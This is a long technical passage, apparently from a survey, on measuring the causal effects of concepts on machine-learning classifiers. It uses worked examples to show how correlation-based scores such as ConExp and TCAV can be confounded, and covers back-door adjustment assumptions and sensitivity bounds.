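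One experiment supports explaining the data rather than the model. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The response was predicted with a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group. Switching to a model with a penalty that spreads weight among correlated genes also helped, because the model itself then spread some of the credit.

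The observational version can also help expose hidden bias. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version assigned credit to body mass index, which the model never saw, because body mass index correlates with the inputs. An auditor might similarly notice that a model depends indirectly on race after its developers removed race from the inputs.

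An explanation can be true to the data without identifying causes in the world. The observational version would assign importance to the blue sticker because stickers and spoilage are correlated. In the gene experiment, it would also assign importance to genes that merely correlate with the 40 real causes. It is useful for choosing which genes to study next, but only an experiment or a causal model can show which ones affect the response.

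Later proposals try to avoid the choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a version that keeps the intervention but allows only realistic combinations of inputs. Because changing one feature in the real world may change others, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes those changes in the feature's total effect. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

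The causal concept effect measures how intervening on a concept changes the model's output, so in that respect it is true to the model. Unlike the interventional Shapley value, it changes the concept before the image or text is generated. The generative process can then adjust the rest of the input to fit, which makes impossible inputs less likely, but someone has to know or assume what those adjustments should be.

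### Auditing a model and advising a person

An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring model treats men and women differently needs to measure gender's effect on the model. Whether gender affects job performance is a separate question, and the answer would not change how the model behaves. To find out whether a model relies on a shortcut, the auditor needs to know the concept's effect on the model, its effect in the world, and something about the direction of causation. Without knowing the direction, a diagnostic model that sensibly uses symptoms would look as bad as the apple classifier.

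Giving advice usually requires knowing a concept's effect in the world. Peeling off the blue stickers would cut the predicted spoilage from 0.74 to 0.26 but wouldn't prevent any apples from spoiling. Similarly, a restaurant owner who relied on BERT's direct effects would expect better service to add 1.42 stars, while the estimate from the raters' average is 0.98. The raters' figure is also only a rough guide, because it comes from edited descriptions rather than actual improvements in service.

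The loan experiment is a harder case because the model's score helps decide what happens to the applicant. Someone who only wants the loan needs to know what would change the score. The experiment set age to the average as it did other features, but applicants can't change their age. They can ask for a smaller loan, and the effect on the model would show whether that improves their chance of approval. A debt adviser who wants to know whether the smaller loan would also be easier to repay needs data on actual repayments.

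## Why correlation-based scores such as TCAV can mislead

To measure the causal concept effect directly, we need pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Many explanation methods avoid this requirement by comparing existing images with and without the concept. This comparison is misleading when the concept tends to appear together with something else the classifier uses.

### The conditional expectation score

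The simplest of these methods is the conditional expectation score (ConExp), which Goyal and colleagues use as a baseline. It is the average output for inputs that have the concept, minus the average output for inputs that lack it:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0]

This is the formula for CaCE without the do-operator. In the bicycle and car example, 90% of the photographs with cars contain a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without. The two averages are therefore

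E[f(x) | C = 1] = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

E[f(x) | C = 0] = 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

and ConExp is 0.865 − 0.135 = 0.73, almost fifteen times the true effect of 0.05. Putting the formula for the score, f = 0.05 + 0.85 B + 0.05 C, into the definition shows where the excess comes from:

ConExp = 0.05 + 0.85 × [P(B = 1 | C = 1) − P(B = 1 | C = 0)] = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.05 + 0.68

The 0.05 is the effect of the car. The other 0.68 is the effect of a bicycle, multiplied by how much more common bicycles are when there is a car. Statisticians call this second part omitted-variable bias. It disappears if the classifier doesn't respond to bicycles, or if bicycles are equally common with and without cars. Collecting more photographs of the same streets doesn't reduce it. The bias can also reverse the sign of ConExp. If the 90% and 10% were swapped, so that bicycles were less common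 when there is a car, ConExp would be 0.05 − 0.68 = −0.63.

Even a perfect classifier can have a large ConExp for a concept that it ignores. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars. If 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green, then 60% of the red bars are horizontal, compared with 40% of the green ones. A perfect classifier gives "horizontal" a score of 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, so its average score is 0.6 for red bars and 0.4 for green bars. ConExp is the difference, 0.2, even though repainting a bar would not change its score.

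### How TCAV works

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) looks inside the classifier. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they used it to find out, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. TCAV has six steps:

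1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. For one of their tests, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images of each concept.
2. Choose a layer and record its activations for both sets. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each activation.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. Its boundary is a flat surface through the space.
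4. Take the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector, v.
5. For each image x of the class under study, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class score rises when the activations start to move in the direction v. This rate is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network.
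6. Report the share of these images for which S(x) is positive.

A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A score of 0.5 is neutral.

Random images also produce a direction, so some scores will be high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with concepts defined by random images. In one layer, dots scored high for zebra images but failed the test. But the test can't detect confounding, because a concept correlated with something important will get a high score in every repetition.

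### How a correlated concept enters the direction

The problem arises in step 3, because a linear classifier uses whatever helps separate the two sets. Suppose a layer has only two activations. One rises by 1 when a bicycle is present, the other rises by 1 when a car is present, and both contain random noise with a variance of 0.25. The "bicycle" score depends only on the bicycle activation, so cars have no effect on it. We now train the linear classifier for cars on street photographs with the usual mix of bicycles.

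The standard linear discriminant gives each activation a weight equal to the difference between its averages in the two sets, divided by its variance within a set. (This simple form applies here because the two activations are uncorrelated within each set.) The variance of the bicycle activation is the noise plus 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the bicycles that come and go. The weights are:

Bicycle activation: 0.8 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 2.35

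Car activation: 1 / 0.25 = 4

The separator uses the bicycle activation because the car activation is noisy and a bicycle is evidence that a car is nearby. The vector for "car" therefore points partly towards bicycles. Moving along it raises the "bicycle" score for every photograph, so TCAV is 1.0 even though the car concept has no effect on that score.

TCAV makes this worse by counting only the signs of the derivatives. If the noise in the car activation had a variance of 0.01, the activation's weight would be 100, and the vector would be within about one and a half degrees of the correct direction. TCAV would still be 1.0, because even that small tilt makes every derivative positive. In a real network the gradient varies from image to image, so the scores are usually less extreme.

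The original TCAV paper contains an example of such a mixed direction. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they connect with the suits and ties that a CEO may wear. Kim later co-wrote the CaCE paper and the review by Yeh and colleagues, which describes a model that responds only to an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and colour may then be close together, so that TCAV links "cat" to the output. Yeh and colleagues conclude that TCAV captures only an association between concept and prediction.

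### Coloured bars and pasted objects

Goyal and colleagues compared both scores with true effects on images that they could edit exactly. In one dataset, each image contains a single red or green bar, and the classifier has to tell whether the bar is horizontal or vertical. They varied how often each colour appeared in each class and trained a small network on each version. To find the true effect of colour, they repainted the bar in every test image without changing its position or width, then averaged the changes in the output.

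For the other dataset, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, at the same size and in the same place each time. They chose these two easily confused classes because classifiers trained on more distinct scenes learned to ignore the object. The split in the table is the percentage of images in each class that contain a red bar or a pasted object, with horizontal bars and bathrooms listed first.

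| Images | Split | True effect | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99/1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98/2 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars | 99/50 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Pasted object | 95/5 | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Pasted object | 99/50 | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

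For the bars, ConExp mostly reflects the dataset. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a ConExp of 0.20, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.64 in the four versions, assuming equally sized classes and test images with the same split. The measured values are only slightly higher. At 99/1, ConExp would range only from 0.98 for a perfect classifier that ignored colour to 1.00 for one that used only colour. The true effect, which was 0.58, could therefore have been almost anything.

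ConExp is closer to the true effect for the pasted objects, exceeding it by 0.10 to 0.19. This is probably because bathrooms and showers look alike, so the scene itself has less influence on the output. In every row of the table, the better of Goyal and colleagues' two generative-model estimates was closer to the true effect than ConExp.

Both scores put the four versions of each dataset in the right order, apart from one tie for TCAV, but TCAV can still rank networks wrongly. In another version of the bars, with a 90/10 split and enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. The true effect of colour was zero, yet TCAV was 1.0, higher than the 0.96 for the network whose true effect was 0.47.

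### In defence of TCAV

The table's columns use different scales. CaCE and ConExp are differences in output, whereas TCAV is a share of images, with a neutral value of 0.5. If moving towards "car" raised the "bicycle" score by a tiny amount for every photograph, a TCAV score of 1.0 would be correct. Kim and colleagues state that their score depends only on the sign of the derivative and that other versions could account for its size. So a TCAV score of 1.00 beside a true effect of 0.58 is not in itself an error. The scores clearly conflict in the cases where the true effect is zero.

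Even there, the classifier may have responded slightly to colour. TCAV normally uses the gradient of the logit, while Goyal and colleagues report changes in the final prediction. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, repainting a bar could change the logit without visibly changing the probability. They don't report effects on the logit, so their results can't rule this out. If this happened, the TCAV score would be technically defensible, but it would still be wrong to read a score of 1.0 as a sign that colour drives the predictions.

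Another defence of TCAV is that it measures how sensitive the later layers are to a direction in an earlier one, which is different from the effect of changing the input. The two can differ, as they do in the bottleneck models that fail to detect cars at night, and both can be worth knowing. This defence holds only if the direction represents the concept and little else.

Better concept examples can make TCAV less likely to mislead. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on images of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed at the bottom. In the version without caption noise, the word always matched the picture, so the two were perfectly confounded. Kim and colleagues used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate measure of how much it relied on the picture. TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely, probably because the caption examples had all their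 other pixels shuffled, which removed the picture.

The same remedy works in the example with two activations. If bicycles are equally common in the examples with and without cars, the separator gives the bicycle activation a weight of zero. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises taking all the examples from one class when the concept is a suspected shortcut. This amounts to holding a confounder fixed, as in the back-door adjustment, but it removes only the correlation with the class. Other correlations remain; for example, cars still tend to appear with roads in photographs without bicycles.

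The labels used to obtain concept examples can also introduce confounding. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports that TCAV passed one test but describes that test as circular, because the concept examples and the test classifiers' labels came from the same machine-made labels and shared their confounders.

### Later evidence on entangled concept vectors

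Researchers call a concept vector entangled when it also represents concepts other than the one it is named after. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Explaining Explainability*, using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, red also had a high score.

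Nicolson and colleagues think the network probably didn't use red, because it recognized the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them. Repainting the triangles would have been a stronger test, because a network that treated red as extra evidence for a triangle could also have been right every time. They also found a problem that better examples may not solve. The score for crosses was positive in one layer and negative in the next, although a linear classifier could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

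People often cite high accuracy of this kind as evidence that a vector represents its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) challenge this in *Probing the Probes*. They trained a linear classifier to detect horses, for example, and collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second classifier with these false alarms as its "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, the classifiers trained on false alarms were right 74% of the time on the real concept, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between the ordinary and false-alarm classifiers' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. For sinks and toilets, which often share a room, it was 0.44.

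Some of that similarity arises because the successor's training images were selected using the original classifier. Pictures of cows may also share many visual features with pictures of horses. Still, the experiment shows that a direction trained without any true examples of its concept can be reasonably accurate. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues examined the directions rather than the TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how far off the scores would be.

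In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier only on images without a visible microscope lens. They then inserted an artificial lens into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images in the data used for the audit. The TCAV scores for the lens stayed high and drifted as the percentage changed, even though the classifier stayed the same.

Rane and colleagues repeated the test with a timestamp that had appeared in no training data, on a classifier that had learned to use the lens. The timestamp's share of the total importance ranged from 0.5% to 11% across audit datasets. An equal split among the 18 concepts and classes would give each about 6%. The researchers count any importance for these artefacts as a false positive because the classifier couldn't have learned to rely on them. But a classifier can react to something it has never seen, so the true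 effect of inserting a timestamp might not be zero. The variation across datasets is stronger evidence that the score can mislead, because changing the audit data doesn't change the classifier.

Small samples also make TCAV unstable, and *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) discusses averaging over several sets of random images. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces part of the instability to counting each derivative as 0 or 1, depending on whether it is negative or positive. Reducing this instability makes the score more repeatable but does not reduce confounding.

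Some proposed repairs change how the direction is calculated. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out that unrelated variation in the activations tilts a linear classifier's boundary, and they recommend using the difference between the average activations of the two sets instead. To check this, they made pairs of images with and without a concept and measured how the activations changed. The difference of averages was closer to the true change in every layer they tested.

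Using the difference of averages instead of a linear classifier's weights helps with noise but can make confounding worse. In the car example, the difference of averages is 0.8 for the bicycle activation and 1 for the car activation, a ratio of 0.8. The classifier's weights are 2.35 and 4, a ratio of 0.59. In the timestamp test of Rane and colleagues, the version based on averages was steadier than ordinary TCAV, but it still assigned the timestamp about 9% of the importance.

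Another fix is to train several concept vectors together, with a penalty when they point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* for concepts such as beards and neckties, which often occur together in photographs of men. The resulting vectors were almost perpendicular and still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. The method would suit the car example, where the two activations are independent directions. If a network represents two concepts with overlapping directions, forcing the vectors apart introduces a different error. Erogullari and colleagues warn that too strong a penalty produces perpendicular directions that no longer match the concepts.

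Rane and colleagues propose a method, ICON, that addresses omitted-variable bias more directly. It considers all the labelled concepts and the true class together and calculates how much of the variation in a layer each one explains. When two of them could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the stronger one. It attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to both the lens and the timestamp. In simulations with known answers, its error in the two layers before the output was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternative. ICON can't adjust for unlabelled concepts, and it measures a concept's share of a layer's variation rather than how much the concept changes the prediction.

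The criticism by Goyal and colleagues has therefore held up, though it applies most strongly when the concept examples carry the same correlations as the data, and a small effect does not by itself make a high TCAV score wrong. The score, its significance test and the accuracy of the linear classifier can all look good even when the direction is confounded, so TCAV is safer for choosing which concepts to test than for measuring their effects.

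Rane and colleagues recommend follow-up tests even for their own method. When ICON indicated that a model for detecting binge drinking from brain scans relied on the person's sex, they trained a new model on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop supports the suspicion that the original model used sex as a shortcut, but the test compares two different models. Measuring the effect of sex on the original model's predictions would require scans that differ only in the features that sex influences.

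## The assumptions that identify a concept effect

Scans or photographs that differ only in the concept are hard to produce, so an analyst often has only an ordinary collection of inputs, with labels for some of their concepts and the model's output for each one. The analyst can determine the causal concept effect from this collection only under assumptions about where the inputs came from. In statistics, assumptions identify an effect if, combined with the distribution of the data, they leave only one possible value for it. If the assumptions are false, a larger collection makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its error.

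The standard assumptions are consistency, ignorability and overlap. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, adapt them to attributes of a text, such as humour or internet slang, and similar versions work for images. Write x(c) for the input that the generative process would have produced with the concept set to c, and Z for the adjustment set:

Consistency: if an input has C = c, then f(x) = f(x(c))

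Ignorability: among inputs with the same Z, f(x(c)) is independent of C

Overlap: 0 < P(C = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every value z that occurs

Together they turn an average that nobody can observe into one that we can calculate:

E[f(x(c))] = Σ_z E[f(x(c)) | Z = z] · P(Z = z)

= Σ_z E[f(x(c)) | C = c, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

= Σ_z E[f(x) | C = c, Z = z] · P(Z = z)

Ignorability justifies adding the condition C = c in the middle line, and overlap guarantees that some inputs in every group meet that condition. Consistency then lets us replace the hypothetical input x(c) with the actual one, which gives the back-door adjustment formula.

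### Consistency: which change do we mean?

Goyal and colleagues discuss the effect of the concept "male" on the score of a classifier that recognizes doctors. Their ideal intervention would replace each male doctor with a female doctor who is dressed and positioned the same way. This specifies her clothes and pose but not her hair, height or age.

Suppose the "doctor" score is 0.90 for men, 0.85 for women with their hair tied back and 0.65 for women with loose hair. Changing a man into a woman then lowers the score by 0.05 if her hair is tied back and by 0.25 if it is loose. If 60% of the women in the collection have their hair tied back, their average score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.77, and the adjustment formula gives a drop of 0.13. Someone who edits the photographs and always gives the women loose hair will find a drop of 0.25. These results don't conflict, because they measure different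 versions of the change. The drop of 0.13 is the effect of becoming a woman whose hairstyle is picked at random from those of the women in the collection.

A label can also fail to match what the model responds to. If annotators mark every car, including distant ones, but the classifier reacts only to cars in the foreground, the effect of "car" averages a large effect for foreground cars with many zeros for the rest. If the classifier also reacts to vans, and the annotators count vans as "no car", the comparison group already contains part of the treatment. Lin and colleagues assume that the rule for labelling the attribute is exact, and they warn that errors in an estimated rule would add further bias.

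The definition also assumes that a concept can change alone. Goyal and colleagues point out that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. One model that Rountree and colleagues study steers an aircraft that is following another. Its concepts include "climb" and "dive", and exactly one of the two applies at any moment. Switching off "climb" alone would describe an aircraft that is neither climbing nor diving, which their labels do not allow, so they swap the two concepts as a pair. In their driving task, the concepts are "straight", "left" and "right", so "not left" could mean either of the other two.

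Treating mutually exclusive concepts as values of a single concept solves the problem. For example, a restaurant review can praise the food, criticize it or not mention it. The analyst then has to choose one of these values as the reference.

### Ignorability: confounding inside the input

As Goyal and colleagues observe, a fixed classifier's output depends on the concepts only through the image, so two identical images get the same score whatever their history. A photographer's fondness for cities can therefore confound the effect of cars only through other things in the picture, such as roads or tall buildings. By contrast, a patient's recovery may depend on a gene or a diet that left no trace in the hospital's records.

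As with ConExp, a property of the input causes bias only if the classifier responds to it and it is correlated with the concept for some reason other than the concept's influence on it. If the adjustment set includes every such property, ordinary photographs are enough to estimate the concept's effect. In the bicycle and car example, adjusting for bicycles recovers the true effect of cars, 0.05.

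Now suppose that the classifier also responds to roads, which nobody has labelled. With R = 1 for a road, let its score be

f = 0.05 + 0.75 B + 0.05 C + 0.10 R

Roads appear in 80% of the photographs with cars and 30% of those without, whether or not there is a bicycle. Adjusting for bicycles now gives

0.05 + 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.10

so the estimate is twice the true effect. This is the same omitted-variable bias as in ConExp, except that it now arises within groups alike on Z. If roads lowered the score by 0.10 instead of raising it, the estimate would be zero and cars would seem not to matter.

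Lin and colleagues treat this as a problem of consistency, because a summary that leaves out something in the text may no longer determine the outcome, but the bias is the same whichever name is used.

### Two views of back-door adjustment

Goyal and colleagues do not trust back-door adjustment for natural images. They argue that nobody knows the complete causal graph behind a photograph and that in most cases we cannot hope to account for every confounder. They instead approximate the intervention with a model that generates images. But this model learns from the same confounded photographs, so it might still add cars when asked for bicycles. They acknowledge that their method assumes little hidden confounding and that no statistical test can confirm this assumption.

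By contrast, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, require a causal graph at the outset and consider only graphs from which the effect can be identified. For the restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*, their graph has an unmeasured common cause behind the diner's opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise. These four opinions affect both the text and the star rating. To find the effect of service, they adjust for the other three opinions. This blocks every back-door path, so they don't need to measure the common cause.

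The adjustment set leaves out the star rating because service influences the rating, and the back-door criterion excludes variables that the treatment affects. If reviewers choose their rating before they write, holding it fixed would remove the part of service's effect on the classifier that passes through the rating.

Their graph treats writing style as an influence on the text that is unrelated to the four opinions. Under that assumption, style causes no bias in a large sample. In a small sample, the reviews that praise the service might happen to be shorter. If the model has learned that long reviews tend to be negative, this chance difference would distort the estimate, so comparing reviews of similar style makes the estimate more precise. But the assumption may be wrong, because people in a bad mood might both complain about the service and write longer reviews. Length would then be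 a confounder that the adjustment set misses.

The assumption of a known graph is more plausible for these reviews than for street photographs. The reviews are short, and the annotated aspects are what people usually discuss after a meal, whereas no similarly short list covers the concepts in a street photograph. Researchers can know that the graph is correct only when they write the data-generating process themselves, as Toker and colleagues do, but the graph then describes a world they invented.

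Gat and colleagues also prove that a hidden concept can make it impossible to tell from observed data which of two concepts has the larger effect. Suppose changing concept A from an old value to a new one raises a model's output by 0.3, and changing concept B raises it by 0.2. Add a hidden concept H that, in the observed data, equals 0 exactly when A has its old value. Then build a second model that adds 0.2 to the first model's output when A has its old value and subtracts 0.2 when H = 0. The two terms always cancel in the observed data, so both models give the same output for every observed input. But an intervention on A leaves H unchanged. In the second model, changing A also removes the added 0.2, so A's effect falls to 0.1, below that of B.

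(The published proof gives these two terms the opposite signs, which would widen the gap between A and B. The argument works with the signs used here.)

A method that uses only the inputs, their labels for the concept in question and the model's outputs must rank A and B the same way for both models, so its ranking is wrong for one model. The proof gives the second model direct access to the concept values, which a real classifier lacks, but a classifier that detects H in the pixels could behave the same way. The companion result, that approximate counterfactuals always rank concepts correctly, is limited by its definition of an approximate counterfactual as one whose errors average out to zero. It is difficult to determine whether edited or retrieved inputs meet that definition.

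### Overlap: too little adjustment and too much

Adjusting for the whole image would deal with confounding, since every confounder leaves a trace in the image, but it would leave no matching images with and without the concept to compare. Each photograph either contains a car or doesn't, so once we know all the pixels, the probability of a car is 0 or 1. The pixels are also effects of the concept, which is why Goyal and colleagues say we can't simply condition on them.

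The analyst needs a summary of the input that includes the confounders but does not reveal whether the concept is present. If the concept is cars, adjusting for roads is useful. But if the analyst also adjusted for headlights and number plates, almost no photographs without cars would be comparable to those with cars, and part of the car itself would be held fixed.

Lin and colleagues measure both sides of this trade-off. One measure, σ², is the average squared error when Z and the concept are used to predict the outcome. It is large when Z leaves out too much. The other measure, ν², comes from a different way of calculating the adjusted average, which gives each input a weight of 1/P(C = c | Z = z). In the bicycle and car example, a photograph with a car has a weight of 1.1 if there is a bicycle and 10 if there isn't. The average squared weight is ν². If a concept appears in a share p of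 every group, then

ν² = 1/p + 1/(1 − p)

This is 4 for p = 0.5, 11.1 for p = 0.9 and 101 for p = 0.99. When ν² is large, a few unusual inputs determine most of the estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested the trade-off on Amazon reviews. They simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. They estimated these effects while adjusting for two to nine of the other categories. As they added categories, the estimates moved closer to the truth, σ² fell and ν² rose. Adding categories was worthwhile because overlap was never a serious problem in these data. On another dataset, one of the detailed learned representations of text made ν² far larger than any simpler summary did.

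### Combinations that never occur

Suppose no photograph in the collection shows a car without a bicycle. The adjustment formula needs an average score for that group, but we can't calculate one from the data. In the original version of the example, the other three scores are 0.95 for both objects, 0.90 for a bicycle alone and 0.05 for neither.

A regression that adds up separate effects would fill in the missing case without any warning. It would estimate from the bicycle photographs that a car adds 0.05 and would predict 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 for a car alone. But a classifier that has only seen cars alongside bicycles may have learned that a car is good evidence of a bicycle. If it gave a car alone a score of 0.60, the average effect would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.30 instead of 0.05, even though the collection would look the same.

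One solution is to estimate the effect only for the photographs that have cars. All of them also have bicycles, and some bicycle photographs have no car, so the data identify the effect of removing the cars, which is 0.05. Lin and colleagues point out that identifying this effect on the treated requires only that no group consist entirely of treated cases.

Alternatively, we can use the fact that the missing score is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The effect in photographs without bicycles is therefore between −0.05 and 0.95. Averaging this with the 0.05 for photographs with bicycles gives an overall effect between 0 and 0.50.

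Rountree and colleagues avoided missing combinations for the aircraft by comparing only pairs of label combinations that each occur in at least 100 test inputs. They could not do this for a bird classifier with 112 attributes, such as a yellow belly or a pointed beak, because the labels describe the species rather than the individual bird, and too few images have labels that differ in the way this comparison needs. Instead, they set each attribute's internal representation to zero, which shows how the network responds to a missing attribute but may not match any real bird.

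### What access to the model changes

We can also create the missing photograph by adding a car to a picture of an empty street, and then run the classifier on it. Medical researchers don't have this option. We can run as many models as we like on any input we can produce, as often as we like. The output contains no noise unless the model itself is random, as when a language model samples its answers, and we can average that noise out over repeated queries.

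If a coin toss decides which photographs get a car, ignorability holds by design, as it does in a randomized medical trial. The remaining difficulty is the editing, because an editor that also adds a road whenever it adds a car reintroduces the confounder.

The output for a new kind of input may also have little to do with how the model behaves in use. A classifier returns a score for an image of a car floating in the sky, even though its training didn't determine what that score should be. The score is a fact about the classifier, but whether it belongs in the average depends on whether anyone expects the classifier to see such images.

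Ignorability is even easier to satisfy when the intervention is inside the network. In the networks of Rountree and colleagues, everything that reaches the output passes through the vectors that represent the concepts. Once they fix those vectors, only random noise in the final stage can change the output. Nothing earlier in the network influences that noise, so no confounder can affect the vectors and also reach the output by another route.

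This doesn't guarantee that a vector represents the concept it is named after. When Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft's list, its vector should have had almost no influence, but in one version of the network it accounted for 98% of the total effect. Training the network with additional penalties, meant to make each concept's effect match its label, reduced its share to 28%. Ignorability held in both cases, but an effect attributed to that vector would not be the effect of the placebo.

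### Finding concepts that nobody labelled

If the labelled concepts don't account for the model's predictions, a concept may be missing. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score based on this idea. It takes the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only the concept scores, subtracts the accuracy of guessing, and divides by the same difference for the original model. A score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the model's accuracy.

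Their example is a model that checks whether an odd number of its yes/no features are present, where each feature is present half the time. The score is 1 when all the features are included as concepts, but it falls to 0 when one is left out, because the others don't help predict the answer.

A high completeness score is weaker evidence than a low one. In the example with unlabelled roads, the classifier's output is at least 0.80 with a bicycle and at most 0.20 without one, so bicycle labels alone would recover every predicted class. A completeness score based on predicted classes would be 1, even though the missing road labels double the estimated effect of cars. The more strongly an unlabelled concept correlates with the labelled ones, the less its absence lowers the score and the more bias it can cause.

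Other methods look for missing concepts directly. *OCCAM* (2026) proposes concepts for each image without a fixed vocabulary, removes them one at a time and records how the classifier's prediction changes. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tests many candidate concepts on language models that make yes-or-no decisions. For each candidate, it creates two versions of each input, one that promotes the concept and one that diminishes it, and counts the inputs for which the two decisions differ. Suppose promoting the concept changes 40 decisions from no to yes and 15 from yes to no. If the concept had no overall effect, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

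Such a search can find properties that the model responds to, which is one of the two conditions for a confounder. The analyst can then label these properties and check whether they are correlated with the concept under study. The search can miss a concept that nobody proposes, and the counting test would also miss one that changes as many decisions in one direction as in the other.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the influence of a hidden variable without finding it. They consider a variable that affects both the image and its concept labels, as poor light might affect both a photograph of a bird and an annotator's description of its feathers. They use an instrument, which is a variable related to the concept but independent of the hidden variable. Their instrument is the true class of the image. The method has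 these steps:

1. Replace each image's concept labels with their average for its class. If the hidden variable is equally common in every class, its influence on these averages is the same everywhere and drops out of comparisons between classes.
2. Train a network to predict the averaged labels from the image.
3. Use the predicted labels to predict the class.

In simulations, the ordinary method's error persisted as the sample grew, while the new method came closer to the true concepts. It recovered them fully when the class and the hidden variable affected the data in perpendicular directions.

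The approach makes sense for features that define a class, such as a species' yellow belly, but not for the cars. The average car label is 0.9 in photographs with bicycles and 0.1 in the others, so after step 1 the "car" label only copies the bicycle label. The method also builds a new model that predicts through concepts. To explain an existing network, Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using the corrected labels in TCAV.

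### Bounds for unmeasured concepts

If the missing concept can't be found, it may still be possible to bound the error it could cause. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) divides the available methods into two groups. Some calculate a range for the effect, given an assumed strength of hidden confounding. Others calculate how strong the confounding would have to be to explain the effect away.

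Without any assumption about strength, the range of possible effects is very wide. In the original bicycle and car example, the average score is 0.865 with cars and 0.135 without. Half of the photographs have no car, and their average score with one added could be anything from 0 to 1. The average with cars everywhere is therefore between 0.4325 (half of 0.865) and 0.9325 (that plus 0.5). By the same reasoning, the average with cars nowhere is between 0.0675 and 0.5675, so the effect is between −0.135 and 0.865. For a yes/no concept and a score from 0 to 1, this range always has a width of 1 and always includes zero. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) likewise warns that bounds based only on the limits of the outcome may be wide.

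Most methods therefore add a parameter for the strength of the hidden confounding. In the framework of *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026), this parameter controls the width of the range, which shrinks to a single value when the analyst allows no hidden confounding. The version that Lin and colleagues use for text is

estimate ± σ · ν · C_Y · C_D

Here C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the omitted variables explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase ν². The analyst has to choose both.

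For a classifier without randomness, C_Y is easy to choose. All the remaining variation in the score must come from properties of the input that are missing from Z, whereas in a medical study some of it is chance. So C_Y = 1 if we count everything omitted. In the example with unlabelled roads, σ = 0.043 and ν = 3.33. Including roads would double ν², from 11.1 to 22.3, so C_D is also about 1. The range is 0.10 ± 0.14, or −0.04 to 0.24. It contains the true effect of 0.05, but we can't tell from it whether cars raise or lower the score.

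Lin and colleagues also divide the size of the estimate by σν to get a robustness value. Here it is 0.10 / 0.143 = 0.70, so omitted properties could change the sign only if C_Y × C_D exceeded 0.70.

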